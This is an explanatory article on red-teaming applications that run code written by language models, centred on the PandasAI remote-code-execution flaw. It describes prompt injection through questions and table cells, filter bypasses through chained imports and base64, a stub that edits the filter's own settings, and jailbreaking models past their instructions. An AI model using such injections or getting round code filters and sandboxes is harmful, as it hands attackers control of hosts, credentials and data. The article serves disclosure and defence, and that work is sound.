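# Red-teaming applications that run code written by language models: tracing execution risk in analytics workflows

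## How a question becomes running code in an analytics application

Analytics applications answer questions about tables of data, such as sales ledgers, sensor logs or customer records. For a long time, users either wrote a query in SQL, the language most databases accept, or picked from reports a developer had prepared. In many newer applications, the user types a question in ordinary language, a large language model (LLM) writes a short program to answer it, and the application runs that program on the data.

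Usually nobody reads the program before it runs. Security evaluators therefore attack these applications, with the owners' consent, to find out whether an outsider could make one run code the outsider chooses. They call this red-teaming.

PandasAI, a popular Python library of this kind, is aimed at business analysts, data scientists and engineers, and particularly at people who know neither SQL nor Python. An example in its documentation uses a table of sales figures for ten countries and the request "Which are the top 5 countries by sales?" This harmless request passes through every stage that a hostile one would.

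### From the question to the answer

The question starts in a text box, which is a source, meaning a place where content that an outsider can influence enters the application. The table is also a source if someone else supplied it. Developers easily overlook this because they think of the table as the subject of the question and forget that the model also reads parts of it.

Before sending the question to the model, the application inserts it into a prompt template, which is text that the developer wrote in advance. LlamaIndex's *Pandas Query Engine*, the guide to a similar tool, gives one in full. The template starts with a statement that the model is working with a data frame (the table object in pandas, Python's usual library for tables), followed by the table's first rows, some instructions and the user's question. One instruction is to write code whose last line Python's `eval()` function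 can evaluate. PandasAI works in much the same way. According to PandasAI's *NL Layer*, the library sends the model the question, the column headers and five to ten rows.

The developer's instructions, a sample of the table and the user's words reach the model as one run of text, and the model can't reliably tell who wrote which part. This makes the application vulnerable to prompt injection, which is input that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The injection is direct if the attacker types it into the question box, and indirect if the attacker hides it in data that the model reads, such as a column header. Long templates give some accidental protection. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps*, found that the model often overlooked a short hostile request inside PandasAI's much longer template, but they also found ways around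 this.

The model replies with code. For the sales question, a correct reply could be as short as this:

`df.nlargest(5, "sales")["country"]`

The line takes the five rows with the largest sales and keeps the country names. It is still only text, so even if it is wrong or malicious, it has no effect until the application passes it to an execution sink, an operation that runs text as instructions. In Python the usual sinks are `exec` and `eval`. Other sinks include command shells and, when the model writes SQL, database engines. PandasAI runs the code "locally", which means on whatever machine hosts the library, such as an analyst's laptop or a company's server.

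The model and the sink are separated by a trust boundary, a point where content passes from a less trusted part of a system to a more trusted one. NVIDIA's *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* (November 2025) argues that because the model follows instructions from untrusted input, the code it writes is untrusted too. This seems plainly right, and much of an evaluator's work on these applications follows from it. Developers can easily miss the boundary because they chose the model and pay for it, so they tend to treat its output as their own. If nothing checks or confines the code at this boundary, a successful injection becomes remote code execution (RCE), an outsider's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine.

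Developers can put two main kinds of control there, sanitisation and sandboxing. Sanitisation means inspecting or rewriting the generated code to remove dangerous operations before it runs. A filter might reject any program that loads Python's module for operating-system commands. A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits what running code can reach, regardless of what the code contains. Sanitisation works only if the filter recognises the dangerous code, and NVIDIA's evaluators got past PandasAI's filter. LlamaIndex also filters generated code to some extent, but its developers still advise against using the tool in production without "heavy sandboxing or virtual machines".

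Then the result goes back to the user. PandasAI's *Chat* lists tables and charts among the possible formats. LlamaIndex can call the model a second time to turn the raw output into a sentence. If the code fails, PandasAI's error correction retries up to three times by default.

Some applications are agents, in which the model works in repeated steps and reads the output of one step before it writes the next. The data-frame agent from LangChain, another framework for building LLM applications, puts the first five rows in the prompt and then allows up to fifteen rounds by default. Repeated steps give indirect injection another route, because a hostile cell in row 40,000, which would never reach the model that writes the code in a single-pass design, can reach it in an agent once an earlier step prints that row.

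### Why developers let the model write code

A fixed set of queries would handle the sales question. "Show the top rows by some column" is one function with two settings, and the model would only have to choose the function and fill in the settings. NVIDIA's AI Red Team recommends this design, in which the application reads the model's reply for its intent and maps that intent to a predefined set of permitted functions. An attacker cannot call an operation outside that set, provided the functions treat their settings as plain values.

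In a second question, the user asks for the ranking by growth, leaving out any country where a single order made the difference, and a forecast for next quarter. A menu of predefined functions can handle this only if its developer anticipated the request. *Open Tabular Insight Extraction* (Gomm, de Rijke and Hulsebos, 2026), a survey of systems that answer questions from tables, notes that predefined functions give tighter control but limit what people can ask. Most of the systems in the survey generate SQL or Python.

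Running generated code also has commercial appeal. According to Google's *Beyond the dashboard*, customers say that complex one-off questions take days or weeks to answer, and that only a few experts have the skills to answer them. Google's analytics product Looker now has a Code Interpreter, which writes and runs Python to forecast sales, find outliers or follow groups of customers over time. Google Cloud's *Enable and use the Code Interpreter* acknowledges that the tool's answers may vary more than the standard product's, because Python is more flexible than a structured query language.

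Models also seem to perform better when they write their instructions as code. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) had 17 models attempt 82 tasks that typically needed several tools. The models gave their instructions in Python, in plain text or in JSON, a rigid format for structured data. Python gave the highest success rate for 12 of the 17. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of the tasks in Python, 53.7% in text and 52.4% in JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with Python. The advantage was smaller on tasks that took only a single call. Wang, Chen and colleagues suggest that code helps because it has loops and variables, which let a model do in one reply what would otherwise take several. Code can also use existing packages, its error messages help the model correct itself, and models have seen a great deal of it in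 training.

Those models are several generations old, and the tasks included travel planning and web browsing as well as finance, so the percentages are weak evidence about analytics products today. The reasons are probably less dated, and developers have acted on them. Hugging Face's *Secure code execution*, part of the manual for a library of code-writing agents, cites the experiment to justify the design and also warns that the design carries higher risk.

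### Who might attack, and what the code can reach

The most obvious attacker is an ordinary user. On a public website that could be anyone, and inside a company it could be a dishonest employee or someone with a stolen login. Liu and colleagues point out that the attacker needs little knowledge of computer security, because the attack is written in natural language. Some settings have no such attacker. For example, an analyst who runs PandasAI on her own laptop can already run any code there, so she gains nothing by tricking the model into running it.

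The same analyst becomes a possible victim when she opens a file that somebody else wrote. The file's author can put instructions in a header or cell for the model to read when she asks a question. If a company loads a supplier's price list every night, an intruder at the supplier can change the company's table without sending a file to anyone or breaking into the company's systems. Similarly, NVIDIA notes that if an assistant searches a user's mailbox, anyone who can email that user can add to what the model reads.

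*Data Agents Under Attack* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a threat model, the list of attackers and powers that a security test assumes, that covers internal users and outside contributors of data. The two could conspire, but most of the attacks in the study do not require it. A contributor can plant content that an honest user later triggers with an ordinary prompt, such as the sales question. The threat model assumes that attackers cannot alter the model, the application's code, its policies or the database software, so every attack has to arrive through a question or through data. This gives evaluators a convenient place to start looking.

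Hugging Face counts a compromised model as a possible origin of harmful code, but rates the risk as extremely low for well-known models on secure infrastructure. In *From Prompts to Pwns*, a talk from NVIDIA's red team, Lynch and Harang (2025) warn developers that attackers can potentially control the model, and advise them to be very careful about which tools it can use. This advice covers both compromised models and injection.

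What hostile code can do depends on where it runs. An ordinary call to `exec` runs code in the application's process, with the application's permissions. Hostile code run this way can usually reach three things.

- **Data.** The code can read the table in question and often much else. Applications may connect to a database through a shared service account, and Wang and colleagues warn that such an account can have broader rights than the person asking. A sales clerk's question might then run with access to the payroll.
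- **Credentials.** Most of the applications that Liu and colleagues examined kept their OpenAI API keys, the secret strings that give access to a paid model service, in environment variables. These are settings that any code in the process can normally read.
- **Network.** With an outgoing connection, the code can send what it finds to the attacker, or fetch further programs. Egress control, a limit on the outside network addresses that running code may contact, addresses this directly.

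Liu and colleagues tested 51 applications and achieved remote code execution (RCE) on 16. Sixteen could also contact arbitrary outside addresses. The team chose applications likely to have the flaw, so a third is not an estimate for analytics software in general. NVIDIA's red team still found open network access, along with secrets stored in plain text, among the recurring failures in agents it assessed in 2026.

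Library developers know about these risks, and several let whoever builds the application decide whether to accept them. LangChain's data-frame agent won't start unless the developer turns on the `allow_dangerous_code` option. PandasAI's *Code Execution and Sandbox Environment* describes a sandbox that runs generated code in an isolated Docker container with its own file system, no network access and limits on resources. PandasAI's developers strongly recommend the sandbox for public-facing applications, untrusted input and production use, but someone has to install it separately and turn it on.

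### Testing the application, and testing the model

Red-teaming a chatbot often means trying to make the model say something harmful. The usual method is jailbreaking, or wording a prompt to get around the limits the model's makers set. This tests the model, and the evidence is a transcript of the conversation.

Red-teaming here means testing the whole application, including the template, the filter, the interpreter, the account permissions and the network. The evaluator mainly produces a trace, a step-by-step record of how content travels from a source to an execution sink and which checks it meets on the way. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA research shows how agentic AI fails under attack* reports that the new risks appear in the interactions between models, tools, data sources and memory stores, which is why the test has to cover all of them together. A model that passes every test of harmful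 speech can still be part of an application that gives an attacker control of its server, because code can be dangerous to run without being offensive to read, as with a line of Python that opens a file of passwords.

The results from Liu and colleagues support this. Of the 16 applications open to RCE, a plain request was enough to exploit seven. Another seven required the attackers to get the model to ignore its instructions or safety training, so skill at jailbreaking is still useful as one step in a trace. The other two required the attackers to get around restrictions on the code.

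The same team had a practical reason to distrust transcripts, because some applications returned believable output that the model had made up without running the code. The evaluators therefore asked for results that a model is unlikely to guess, such as a random string's hash (a fixed-length fingerprint calculated from the text).

### Hostile code and buggy code

The PandasAI documentation prints a wrong answer under its sales example. It lists China, the United States, Japan, Germany and Australia, but the United Kingdom ranks fifth in the table, with 3,200 to Australia's 2,600. France also ranks above Australia. The generated code may have been faulty, or someone may have edited the table after recording the answer. Either way, this is an ordinary bug, and the likely harm is an error in a sales presentation.

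*Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, defines an attacker as a person who intends to disrupt a system or to get information, actions or resources they have no right to. That intent may not show in the code. Hugging Face mentions cases in which a model attempted to run potentially dangerous code with no attacker involved. A command that deletes a folder does the same harm whether the model produced it by mistake or someone asked for it, which is one reason to use a sandbox even when every user is honest.

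Evaluators need different methods to find bugs and hostile code. Bugs turn up at some rate in normal use, so a team can estimate that rate from a sample of normal questions. Many bugs also raise an error, which the retry step then repairs. An attacker chooses the input and can keep trying until an attack works, even if only one attempt in a thousand does. Hostile code can run without an error and return the correct five countries while also doing whatever else it was written to do, so a long record of right answers is poor evidence that an application is safe.

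## PandasAI: how a red team traced a prompt to code execution

During a routine security evaluation, NVIDIA's AI Red Team reviewed an internal analytics workflow that the company had built on PandasAI. The team found that someone who could type a question could also run commands on the machine that hosted the library. The flaw is now CVE-2024-12366 in the CVE list, the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities.

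The team published two demonstrations. In the prompt test, a hostile question passes through the whole workflow and results in a command running on the host. The stub test uses a harmless question and replaces the model with a few lines of fixed code.

### What the filter checked and what it missed

In its first pass, the team confirmed that PandasAI sanitised the generated code before running it. Many comparable tools had no such filter. Liu and colleagues, who attacked an earlier version of the library, credited its developers with good security awareness for building one.

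The filter starts from a list of permitted modules, which are packages of code that a Python program loads with an `import` statement. By default, PandasAI permits seven: pandas, numpy, matplotlib, seaborn, datetime, json and base64. These cover tables, arithmetic, charts, dates and two common data formats. Python's operating-system module, `os`, is not on the list, so a program that tries to import it directly should fail the check.

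Python's way of loading modules makes such a list weaker than it looks. When one module imports another for its own use, the imported module usually becomes reachable through the first. Python's standard `statistics` module is a harmless example. It imports `math`, so a program that has imported only `statistics` can still write this and get 4.0:

`statistics.math.sqrt(16)`

A filter that checks only the import lines finds only `statistics`. But large packages such as pandas import many other modules, some of which can run operating-system commands. NVIDIA's deeper pass found that code generated by PandasAI could call functions in untrusted modules that the trusted libraries had imported. The list restricted only what the code could import directly, which was much less than its developers needed to restrict. Liu and colleagues also list imports chained through permitted packages among the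 methods that work against Python filters, so the technique is not unusual.

Blocking one such path leaves the others open, and they are hard to list in full because they change whenever pandas or numpy reorganises its internal files. A developer who reviews a similar filter should therefore check which functions the code can reach after its imports have run, since the list of permitted names does not show this.

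NVIDIA attributes the problem to using static sanitisation, which checks a program's text before it runs, on code that a model writes afresh for every question. A Python program can assemble names and commands while it runs, so a blocked word need not appear in the text that the filter checks. The `base64` module, one of the seven permitted, makes this easier. It converts data to and from an encoded form made of ordinary characters. This has legitimate uses, such as embedding a chart in a web page, but it also lets a program hide blocked words from the filter.

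PandasAI's documentation describes the permitted libraries as "sandboxed" so that malicious code cannot run. Liu and colleagues also call the filter a custom sandbox. The term overstates the protection, because the filter only sanitises the generated code, which ran in the same process as PandasAI.

If an application needs a module outside the seven, such as the machine-learning library scikit-learn, developers can also weaken the filter by adding it to the list. The documentation warns that PandasAI can't restrict added modules and that they make arbitrary code execution possible. Two companies running the same version of PandasAI may therefore have different filters.

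### Following the hostile question

In the internal workflow, a topic guardrail first screened each question by prompting a model to check whether it was on a permitted subject. If it was, a preprocessing step extracted two values from the question, one describing the data the user wanted and the other describing the type of plot. The model wrote code from these values, PandasAI's filter inspected the code, and the application ran it.

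A hostile question had to pass through all of these steps intact. NVIDIA describes the team's prompt as having five layers, each written for a different step. Lynch and Harang, who both took part in the work, suggest asking three questions when tracing such a path: which inputs can an attacker control, what lies downstream and how can it fail, and what does the application finally invoke and where does that run? The table applies these questions to the workflow.

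| Step | Who controls the content | What check applies | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic guardrail | The user writes the question, and the developer writes the guardrail prompt around it. | A model decides whether the subject is permitted. | The model read the attacker's text together with the developer's, so the text could influence the decision. |
| Extraction of input variables | The model produces two values, data and plot type, from the user's text. | NVIDIA describes none. | The attacker's wording dictated a value, and the next step accepted it as a description of data. |
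| Code generation | The model writes the code, guided by the template and the extracted values. | The template tells the model what kind of code to write, and the model's safety training may make it refuse. | The model followed instructions inside a value that should have held only data. |
| Code filter | The attacker, through the code that the model has written. | PandasAI inspects the code for modules and operations that it does not permit. | Dangerous functions remained reachable through modules that permitted libraries had imported, and an encoding hid the final command. |
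| Execution | The attacker, through code that has passed the filter. | None. The application ran the code without isolating it. | Nothing limited the code's reach, so the command ran on the host. |

The extraction step is the easiest to overlook. An engineer who starts reading at the code-generation step finds a variable called something like "data", produced by the application's own preprocessing, and can mistake the attacker's text for internal information. Lynch and Harang's rule is "Once tainted, always untrusted", meaning that content from an outsider stays suspect however many steps have processed it. To apply the rule, the evaluator has to start at the question box and follow the text forwards.

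The five steps in the table provide less protection than five separate barriers would. In the first three, a model reads text that the attacker has influenced, and one carefully written question can target all three. They are likely to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates would be a mistake. The filter is a different kind of check because it is ordinary software, and the last step has no check.

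Five rows are enough here because the workflow is nearly linear. Lynch and Harang sort agents by autonomy. At their lowest agent level, the application makes a linear chain of calls, and the whole data flow is known in advance. At their highest level, the agent can loop back to earlier steps, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially. PandasAI's internal workflow seems to belong near the bottom of the scale, apart from its retries after an error. For an agent that loops, an evaluator would need either a much longer trace or a rule for choosing which paths to follow.

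The command at the end of the prompt test created an empty file whose name marked it as proof of remote code execution. This was the team's proof of concept, a minimal demonstration that the flaw could be exploited. The command did no damage, but a harmful one would have run the same way.

### Replacing the model with a stub

The team's other demonstration leaves out the model. This addresses a possible objection to the prompt test, which is that a better model might have refused, so developers could fix the problem by switching models.

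The team wrote a stub that connects to PandasAI as a model would but ignores the prompt and always returns the same hostile code. That code was written to open the computer's calculator program and then return the word "worked" as the answer. The team attached the stub to a PandasAI agent, loaded a table of sales by country and asked the sales question from the library's documentation.

The fixed code exploited a further weakness in the filter. PandasAI limited a permitted library to certain functions but kept the list of those functions in an ordinary Python object. Because the generated code ran in the same process, it could change that object, and it extended its own permissions before using them. Safety's *Pandasai*, a copy of the project's release notes, records that version 2.4.0 restricted libraries to specific functions, which looks like the control that the stub test defeated. Other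 products have the same flaw if the code under inspection can write to the settings of the check. In that case, the settings need to move to another process or machine.

The prompt test proves that someone with access only to the question box could run a command on the host, in the workflow and with the model tested. It doesn't prove that the attack would work often or with another model. NVIDIA gives neither the model's name nor a success rate, and the same prompt can produce different code on different runs. The test also doesn't separate the causes, because the file could appear only if the guardrail, the model and the filter all failed and the code ran without isolation.

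Failed attack prompts are limited evidence that an application is safe. If an evaluator tries 20 prompts and none works, the success rate per attempt could still be nearly 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming the attempts are independent and equally likely to succeed. Even at a success rate of 1%, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. These figures probably understate the risk, because an evaluator's 20 prompts are not a random sample of what attackers will write.

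The stub test has no such uncertainty, because the stub returns the same code every time. It proves that if any model produced that code, PandasAI's filter would let it through and the host would run it. Maintainers can rerun the test after each change to see whether that code still runs. The test doesn't prove that any prompt would make a real model write the code. It also skips the internal workflow's guardrail and extraction step, so it provides evidence about the library but little evidence about NVIDIA's own application.

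The stub represents the worst reply that a genuine model might give, not an attacker who can replace the model. Such an attacker would already control the application and would not need a flaw in its filter. PandasAI's documentation claimed that malicious code could not run through the permitted libraries, and supplying malicious code tests that claim directly. Lynch and Harang advise developers to "assume prompt injection". Under that assumption, the stub is a fairer test of the design than a genuine model would be.

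The objection is stronger when a team is deciding how urgent a flaw is. If only a stub can trigger the flaw, an attacker still has to find a suitable prompt, but a flaw that a stranger can trigger by typing is an emergency on any public website. PandasAI's users had reason to treat this flaw as the second kind, because NVIDIA had also shown a working prompt.

Liu and colleagues had already separated the two obstacles differently, using a real model and PandasAI versions from 2023. One prompt contained code to get past the filter but did nothing to overcome the library's long template. Another overcame the template but asked for code that the filter could recognise. Only a prompt that did both gave them remote code execution. Someone who ran just one of the incomplete attacks could have mistaken its failure for evidence that PandasAI was safe.

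The same team also found a weakness that could allow serious harm even when the filter worked as its developers intended. PandasAI allowed generated code to read and write files, so an attacker who could control the model's output could reach files on the host without disguising the code. This is hard to prevent by banning functions, because reading and writing files is part of what pandas is for.

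An evaluator who runs both tests can tell a development team where to focus its work. If the prompts fail but the stub succeeds, the application's safety depends on the model's behaviour, and a model update could remove it. If a prompt makes the model write hostile code but a later control stops it, the host is protected against that code, but the injection is still worth recording. NVIDIA's team got past both the model and the filter. Lynch and Harang remark that most "AI" vulnerabilities need ordinary ones to have any effect. PandasAI is a good example, because prompt injection delivered the code, but a weak filter and an unprotected process let it run a command.

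### What an evaluator should record

A trace is useful to other people only if they can tell from it how far the attack would reach in their own installation. The evaluator therefore needs to record the entry point, the privileges of the process, the data it could access, and a harmless marker that proves the code ran.

The record of an entry point should identify the exact field, file or table, and everyone who can write to it. In CERT Coordination Center's *PandasAI interactive prompt function can be exploited to run arbitrary Python code* (2025), the official notice of the flaw, the attacker is someone with access to the chat prompt. GitLab's *CVE-2024-23752* (2024), an entry in a software company's database of known flaws, describes another route, through a PandasAI feature that generates synthetic tables. An attacker could create a table containing an English description of Python code,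 and the feature would have the code written and then run it. An evaluator who listed only the chat prompt would have missed this route.

Generated code has the privileges of the account it runs under. According to the CERT Coordination Center, hostile code in PandasAI ran in the context of the process running the library. The record should therefore name the account, its permissions and the machine or container. These details vary between applications. Of the 16 applications on which Liu and colleagues achieved remote code execution, four let them obtain root, the account with unrestricted control of a Linux machine. Two of the four were already running as root, and the other two had file permissions that let an ordinary account become root.

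The record also has to include whose machine runs the code. Two of the applications in that study ran the model's Python in the user's browser instead of on a server, so an attacker who typed a hostile question there would mostly be attacking their own computer. The model might be just as easy to manipulate as in the other applications, but the server's owner would face much less risk.

Data within reach means everything the account can read or change. Besides files, databases and credentials, the evaluator should look for other people's sessions. On local copies of vulnerable applications, Liu and colleagues changed an application's source file so that its other users received a false answer. They also showed that an attacker could collect the API keys that other users typed in. Neither attack required those users to do anything unusual. If an application serves everyone from one process,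 one person's question can therefore affect all its users, which is why NVIDIA recommends isolating each user's code.

An evaluator can document this access without copying anything confidential. A list of readable folders is often enough, and if the owners want stronger evidence, they can plant a dummy customer record for the evaluator to retrieve. Liu and colleagues ran their more damaging experiments on local copies to avoid disrupting the public services, and evaluators inside a company can use a test server for the same purpose.

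The marker needs to be something that only running the code could produce, and the evaluator should observe it outside the conversation with the model. NVIDIA's named file meets both conditions, because anyone with access to the host can look for it. The word "worked" would have been poor evidence by itself, since a model could have made it up. The calculator is better evidence, but only on a machine with a screen and someone watching it, so a file is more practical on a remote server.

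An empty marker file shows only that the code could create a file in one folder. The evaluator has to test separately whether the code could read the payroll or contact an outside address, or record these as untested. In PandasAI, either an operating-system command or the ordinary file-writing functions of pandas could have created the file, and these correspond to different flaws with different repairs. The evaluator can tell which one created it by keeping the exact generated code in a restricted part of the record.

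The record should also include the library's version, the permitted modules, and the model's name and settings, since changing any of them can change the result. For the sales question, a usable summary might read: "The question box is on the internal sales page and is open to all staff. The code ran under the reporting account, which is not an administrator but can read the sales and payroll databases. The test created an empty file with the agreed name, and the server's owner confirmed that it was on the disk. We did not test outgoing network access." A manager who has never heard of prompt injection could see from this that payroll data is at risk.

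NVIDIA's published write-up describes the entry point and the markers but omits the privileges of the account that ran the code and the data within its reach, which is understandable for an internal system. Outsiders can therefore judge the flaw in PandasAI much better than the danger to NVIDIA itself.

### From the first report to the CVE

CVE-2024-12366 was published more than 21 months after the first public report of the problem. The dates below come mainly from NVIDIA's timeline. GCVE's *CVE-2024-12366* (2025), a copy of the catalogue record, adds the date the identifier was reserved, and the three earlier CVEs come from GitLab's database.

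| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 29 April 2023 | A researcher with no connection to NVIDIA publicly reports the initial issue. |
| 15 August 2023 | GitLab lists CVE-2023-39661, a code-execution flaw in PandasAI. |
| 21 August 2023 | GitLab lists CVE-2023-39660, another code-execution flaw. |
| 22 January 2024 | GitLab lists CVE-2024-23752, the flaw in the synthetic-table feature. |
| 27 June 2024 | NVIDIA reports additional issues to PandasAI's maintainers. |
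| 16 July 2024 | The maintainers release initial mitigations for the reported proof of concept. |
| 22 October 2024 | NVIDIA asks the CERT Coordination Center to coordinate the disclosure. |
| 20 November 2024 | PandasAI confirms, through that process, that it has mitigated the initial proof of concept. |
| 25 November 2024 | NVIDIA supplies an updated proof of concept that gets past the mitigations. |
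| 9 December 2024 | The CERT Coordination Center reserves the identifier CVE-2024-12366. |
| 11 February 2025 | The CERT Coordination Center publishes the CVE and its notice. |

NVIDIA's discovery looks like part of a series that includes flaws from 2023 and early 2024. Liu and colleagues found two of them in August 2023. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39660* (2023) describes an attack through a crafted request to the prompt function in version 0.8.0 and earlier. GitLab's *CVE-2023-39661* (2023) reports that attackers could also run code through a function called `_is_jailbreak`, whose name suggests it was meant to detect attacks. The maintainers responded by trying to restrict code execution, but in January 2024 attackers could still get in through the synthetic-table feature.

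PandasAI's maintainers released mitigations 19 days after NVIDIA's report, and NVIDIA thanks them for their responsiveness. The mitigations addressed the proof of concept that NVIDIA had sent, but five days after PandasAI confirmed them, NVIDIA sent another that got through. A maintainer who has only one example of a flaw will naturally fix that example. Evaluators can reduce the risk of a partial fix by describing the whole class of failure in the report, here the dangerous functions that remain reachable through permitted libraries, and by supplying several variants from the start.

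NVIDIA's timeline doesn't date either demonstration, so the empty file and the calculator can't be matched with certainty to the June report and the November update. The stub test probably came later in the exchange, because it appears to target the restriction added in version 2.4.0, but this is an inference from the release notes.

The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and software makers handle such disclosures, names five members of NVIDIA's team as the reporters. According to its notice, they got past PandasAI's import restrictions, jailbreak protections and lists of permitted operations. The notice covers version 2.4.3 and earlier. The center warns that an attacker could compromise the host, keep access to it or move on to connected services. By the time the notice appeared, PandasAI had added configurable security settings and a separate sandbox.

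The CERT Coordination Center attributes the flaw to the difficulty of keeping code and data separate in AI chatbots and agents. PandasAI's maintainers could not have solved that problem, since they don't build the models. CERT also says that PandasAI "implicitly trusted" the code that its agent generated and executed. That was a design decision, which the maintainers could change. NVIDIA argues more broadly that the same pattern affects any system that runs generated code without isolation.

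The notice is less convincing where it says that PandasAI's controls failed to distinguish legitimate inputs from malicious ones. NVD's *CVE-2024-12366 Detail*, the entry in the United States government's vulnerability database, likewise places the weakness in the "interactive prompt function". A developer who read only these descriptions might try to build a better detector of malicious questions. That could have stopped the attack in the prompt test, but the input in the stub test was an ordinary question about sales, which a detector should let through.

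## Repairing PandasAI and LlamaIndex: filters compared with enforced limits

PandasAI's maintainers seem to have answered NVIDIA's first report with a detector of this kind. According to the release notes copied by Safety, version 2.2.10 blacklists four names: `os`, `io`, `chr` and `.b64decode`. `io` handles files and other streams of data, `chr` turns a number into a character, and `.b64decode` decodes base64 text. The notes give no dates, but three of the four names match parts of NVIDIA's prompt test, so this was probably the fix of 16 July 2024.

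The list soon rejected harmless phrases such as "through osmosis", whose second word starts with "os", and version 2.2.15 corrected this. The release note describes the fix as an improvement to "query safety", which suggests that PandasAI checked the user's question for the listed names. If so, the list could not have stopped NVIDIA's stub test, where the question was harmless, or an instruction hidden in a table.

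### From banned words to an optional container

After version 2.4.0 restricted the permitted libraries to certain functions, NVIDIA's updated proof of concept of 25 November 2024 showed that the filter still had gaps. This was probably the stub test. If so, it got past both the word list and the function list. The stub's code computed the blocked module's name while running, so the name never appeared in the code as readable text.

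PandasAI's *Introduction to the Advanced Security Agent* describes another defense, a feature then in beta that uses a model to judge whether a query can generate malicious code. NVIDIA considers such checks useful as an extra layer but says attackers can still get past them. Hostile text can influence the model that judges it, which is also a weakness of the topic guardrail in NVIDIA's workflow. NVIDIA gives no failure rate for the checker, so its value is hard to estimate.

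By February 2025, users could also choose between three security settings, which the CERT Coordination Center lists as standard, advanced and none.

In *feat(sandbox): adding docker sandbox*, ArslanSaleem (2025) proposed running the generated code in a Docker container. The project accepted the change on 28 January 2025, two weeks before the CVE appeared. A second maintainer asked whether the container could run without an internet connection, and ArslanSaleem added this. Unlike a filter, a container doesn't have to recognise hostile code. If the code loads `os` and runs a command, the command runs inside the container, where there should be little to steal and no connection for sending it out.

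A reviewer noticed that PandasAI still ran its SQL queries on the host, so they wanted a way to block statements that insert, change or delete data. The second maintainer replied, "Aren't we already checking for that?"

### What version 3 removed

Version 3 of PandasAI made the container the main defence. The *Migration Guide* tells developers to remove the `security` setting and the list of additional permitted modules, and explains that the sandbox now handles security.

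In *Remote Code Execution via Default Insecure exec() in CodeExecutor* (2026), a researcher using the name YLChen-007 reported that default installations of PandasAI version 3 had no protection. According to the report, version 3 had dropped the syntax checks that used to block dangerous imports, and an agent had no sandbox unless the developer supplied one. The project code quoted in the report supports this. An agent sends generated code to its sandbox if it has one, and otherwise passes the code straight to `exec` with all of Python's built-in functions available.

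The accompanying demonstration is weaker evidence than the quoted code. YLChen-007 attacked a test server written to reproduce the vulnerable code path, and the hostile message was itself Python code. When asked for a total count, the server replied only that it had processed the query normally, so there was probably no language model behind it. Like NVIDIA's stub test, the demonstration therefore shows only what happens to hostile code once it exists, which is enough to support a claim about default settings.

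PandasAI's documentation supports the report's main point. Developers have to install the new container sandbox separately and turn it on, so a developer who installs only the main library gets neither the old filter nor the sandbox.

Developers who upgrade are particularly exposed. Someone who had chosen the standard security setting in version 2 would follow the guide and delete the line that sets it. Unless they also installed the sandbox, their application would be less protected than before the upgrade, although it would still answer the sales question correctly.

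INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4998* (2026), a notice from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, records that the person who reported the vulnerability contacted PandasAI's developers early and got no response. INCIBE lists the affected versions as "up to 3.0.0", whereas YLChen-007 lists 3.0.0 and later. Someone running a later release might read INCIBE's notice and assume that upgrading had solved the problem. It is safer to check whether the application passes a sandbox to its agent.

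Almost a year earlier, in April 2025, an outside contributor had proposed limiting what the code executor made available (kira-offgrid, 2025). The proposal was still open that May, and the code that YLChen-007 quotes has no such limit.

Version 3 kept a text check for SQL, but INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4997* (2026) describes a path traversal flaw in that check, which means it could allow access to files outside the permitted location. A few days later, GitLab's *CVE-2026-30273* (2026) listed an SQL injection flaw in the function that runs the queries. These flaws could affect even people who had turned the sandbox on, because its first version still ran SQL on the host. Evaluators reviewing PandasAI today should trace SQL and Python separately and find out which machine runs each.

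### Why reading the code cannot settle what it will do

The simplest filters search a program for forbidden words. A better filter parses the program into a syntax tree, which records the role of each word, so the filter can distinguish a module called `os` from the first two letters of "osmosis". This removes many false alarms. But a syntax tree shows only how the program is written, and in Python that is often not enough to determine what the program will do.

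One reason is that Python looks up names while the program runs. This harmless line calculates a statistic for the sales column:

`getattr(df["sales"], "me" + ending)()`

If `ending` is "an", the line calculates the mean, and if it is "dian", the median. When the value comes from a cell in the table, nobody can tell from the program which function the line will call. A filter could ban `getattr`, but choosing a function by name is a normal part of data analysis, and some pandas methods also accept a function's name as text.

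The other reason is that permitted objects can give code access to objects that nobody meant to permit, which NVIDIA's team exploited in PandasAI. *Sandboxing LLM-generated code execution* (Blondel, Busser and Loisel, 2026) describes an import filter in an early version of the analytics agent built by Pigment, a business-planning company. The filter rejected every import line the model wrote, and after the check the application added its own lines to load pandas and numpy. This is stricter than PandasAI's list, because the generated code can't import anything. Blondel and colleagues still didn't consider it a security boundary, since code with access to pandas may be able to reach the operating-system module through it.

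A better filter would catch more dangerous code, but no filter can judge all code correctly. Mathematicians have known since Alan Turing's work in 1936 that no program can correctly decide, for every other program, whether it will ever perform a given action. A filter can catch everything dangerous if it rejects all code it can't fully analyse, but in pandas that would mean rejecting a great deal of ordinary work. A very small language, such as one that allows only arithmetic on named columns, mostly avoids this difficulty because its programs can't express anything dangerous. However, it gives up much of the flexibility that made generated code attractive.

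Filters are still useful for other reasons. Pigment's model kept adding import lines however the engineers worded the prompt, and each rejected attempt wasted a container, so the engineers ran a simple check for imports before creating the container. The filter could also return the reason for a rejection, which let the model write an acceptable version. NVIDIA also recommends sanitisation as a second layer of defence, mainly against unsophisticated attacks.

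### Letting the database refuse

LlamaIndex's developers have repaired both kinds of generated code. In 2023, Liu and colleagues reported that the pandas query engine ran the model's Python without checking it. The developers added restrictions, but Liu and colleagues later bypassed them through a third-party library, much as NVIDIA's team did with PandasAI.

The repair of CVE-2024-12911, a flaw in how LlamaIndex handled SQL, took another approach. Ma, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities*, explain that LlamaIndex sent the model's SQL directly to SQLite, a database engine that keeps each database in a file. SQLite's `ATTACH DATABASE` command opens a second database alongside the first and creates its file if it doesn't exist, so an attacker who could influence the query could create files on the host.

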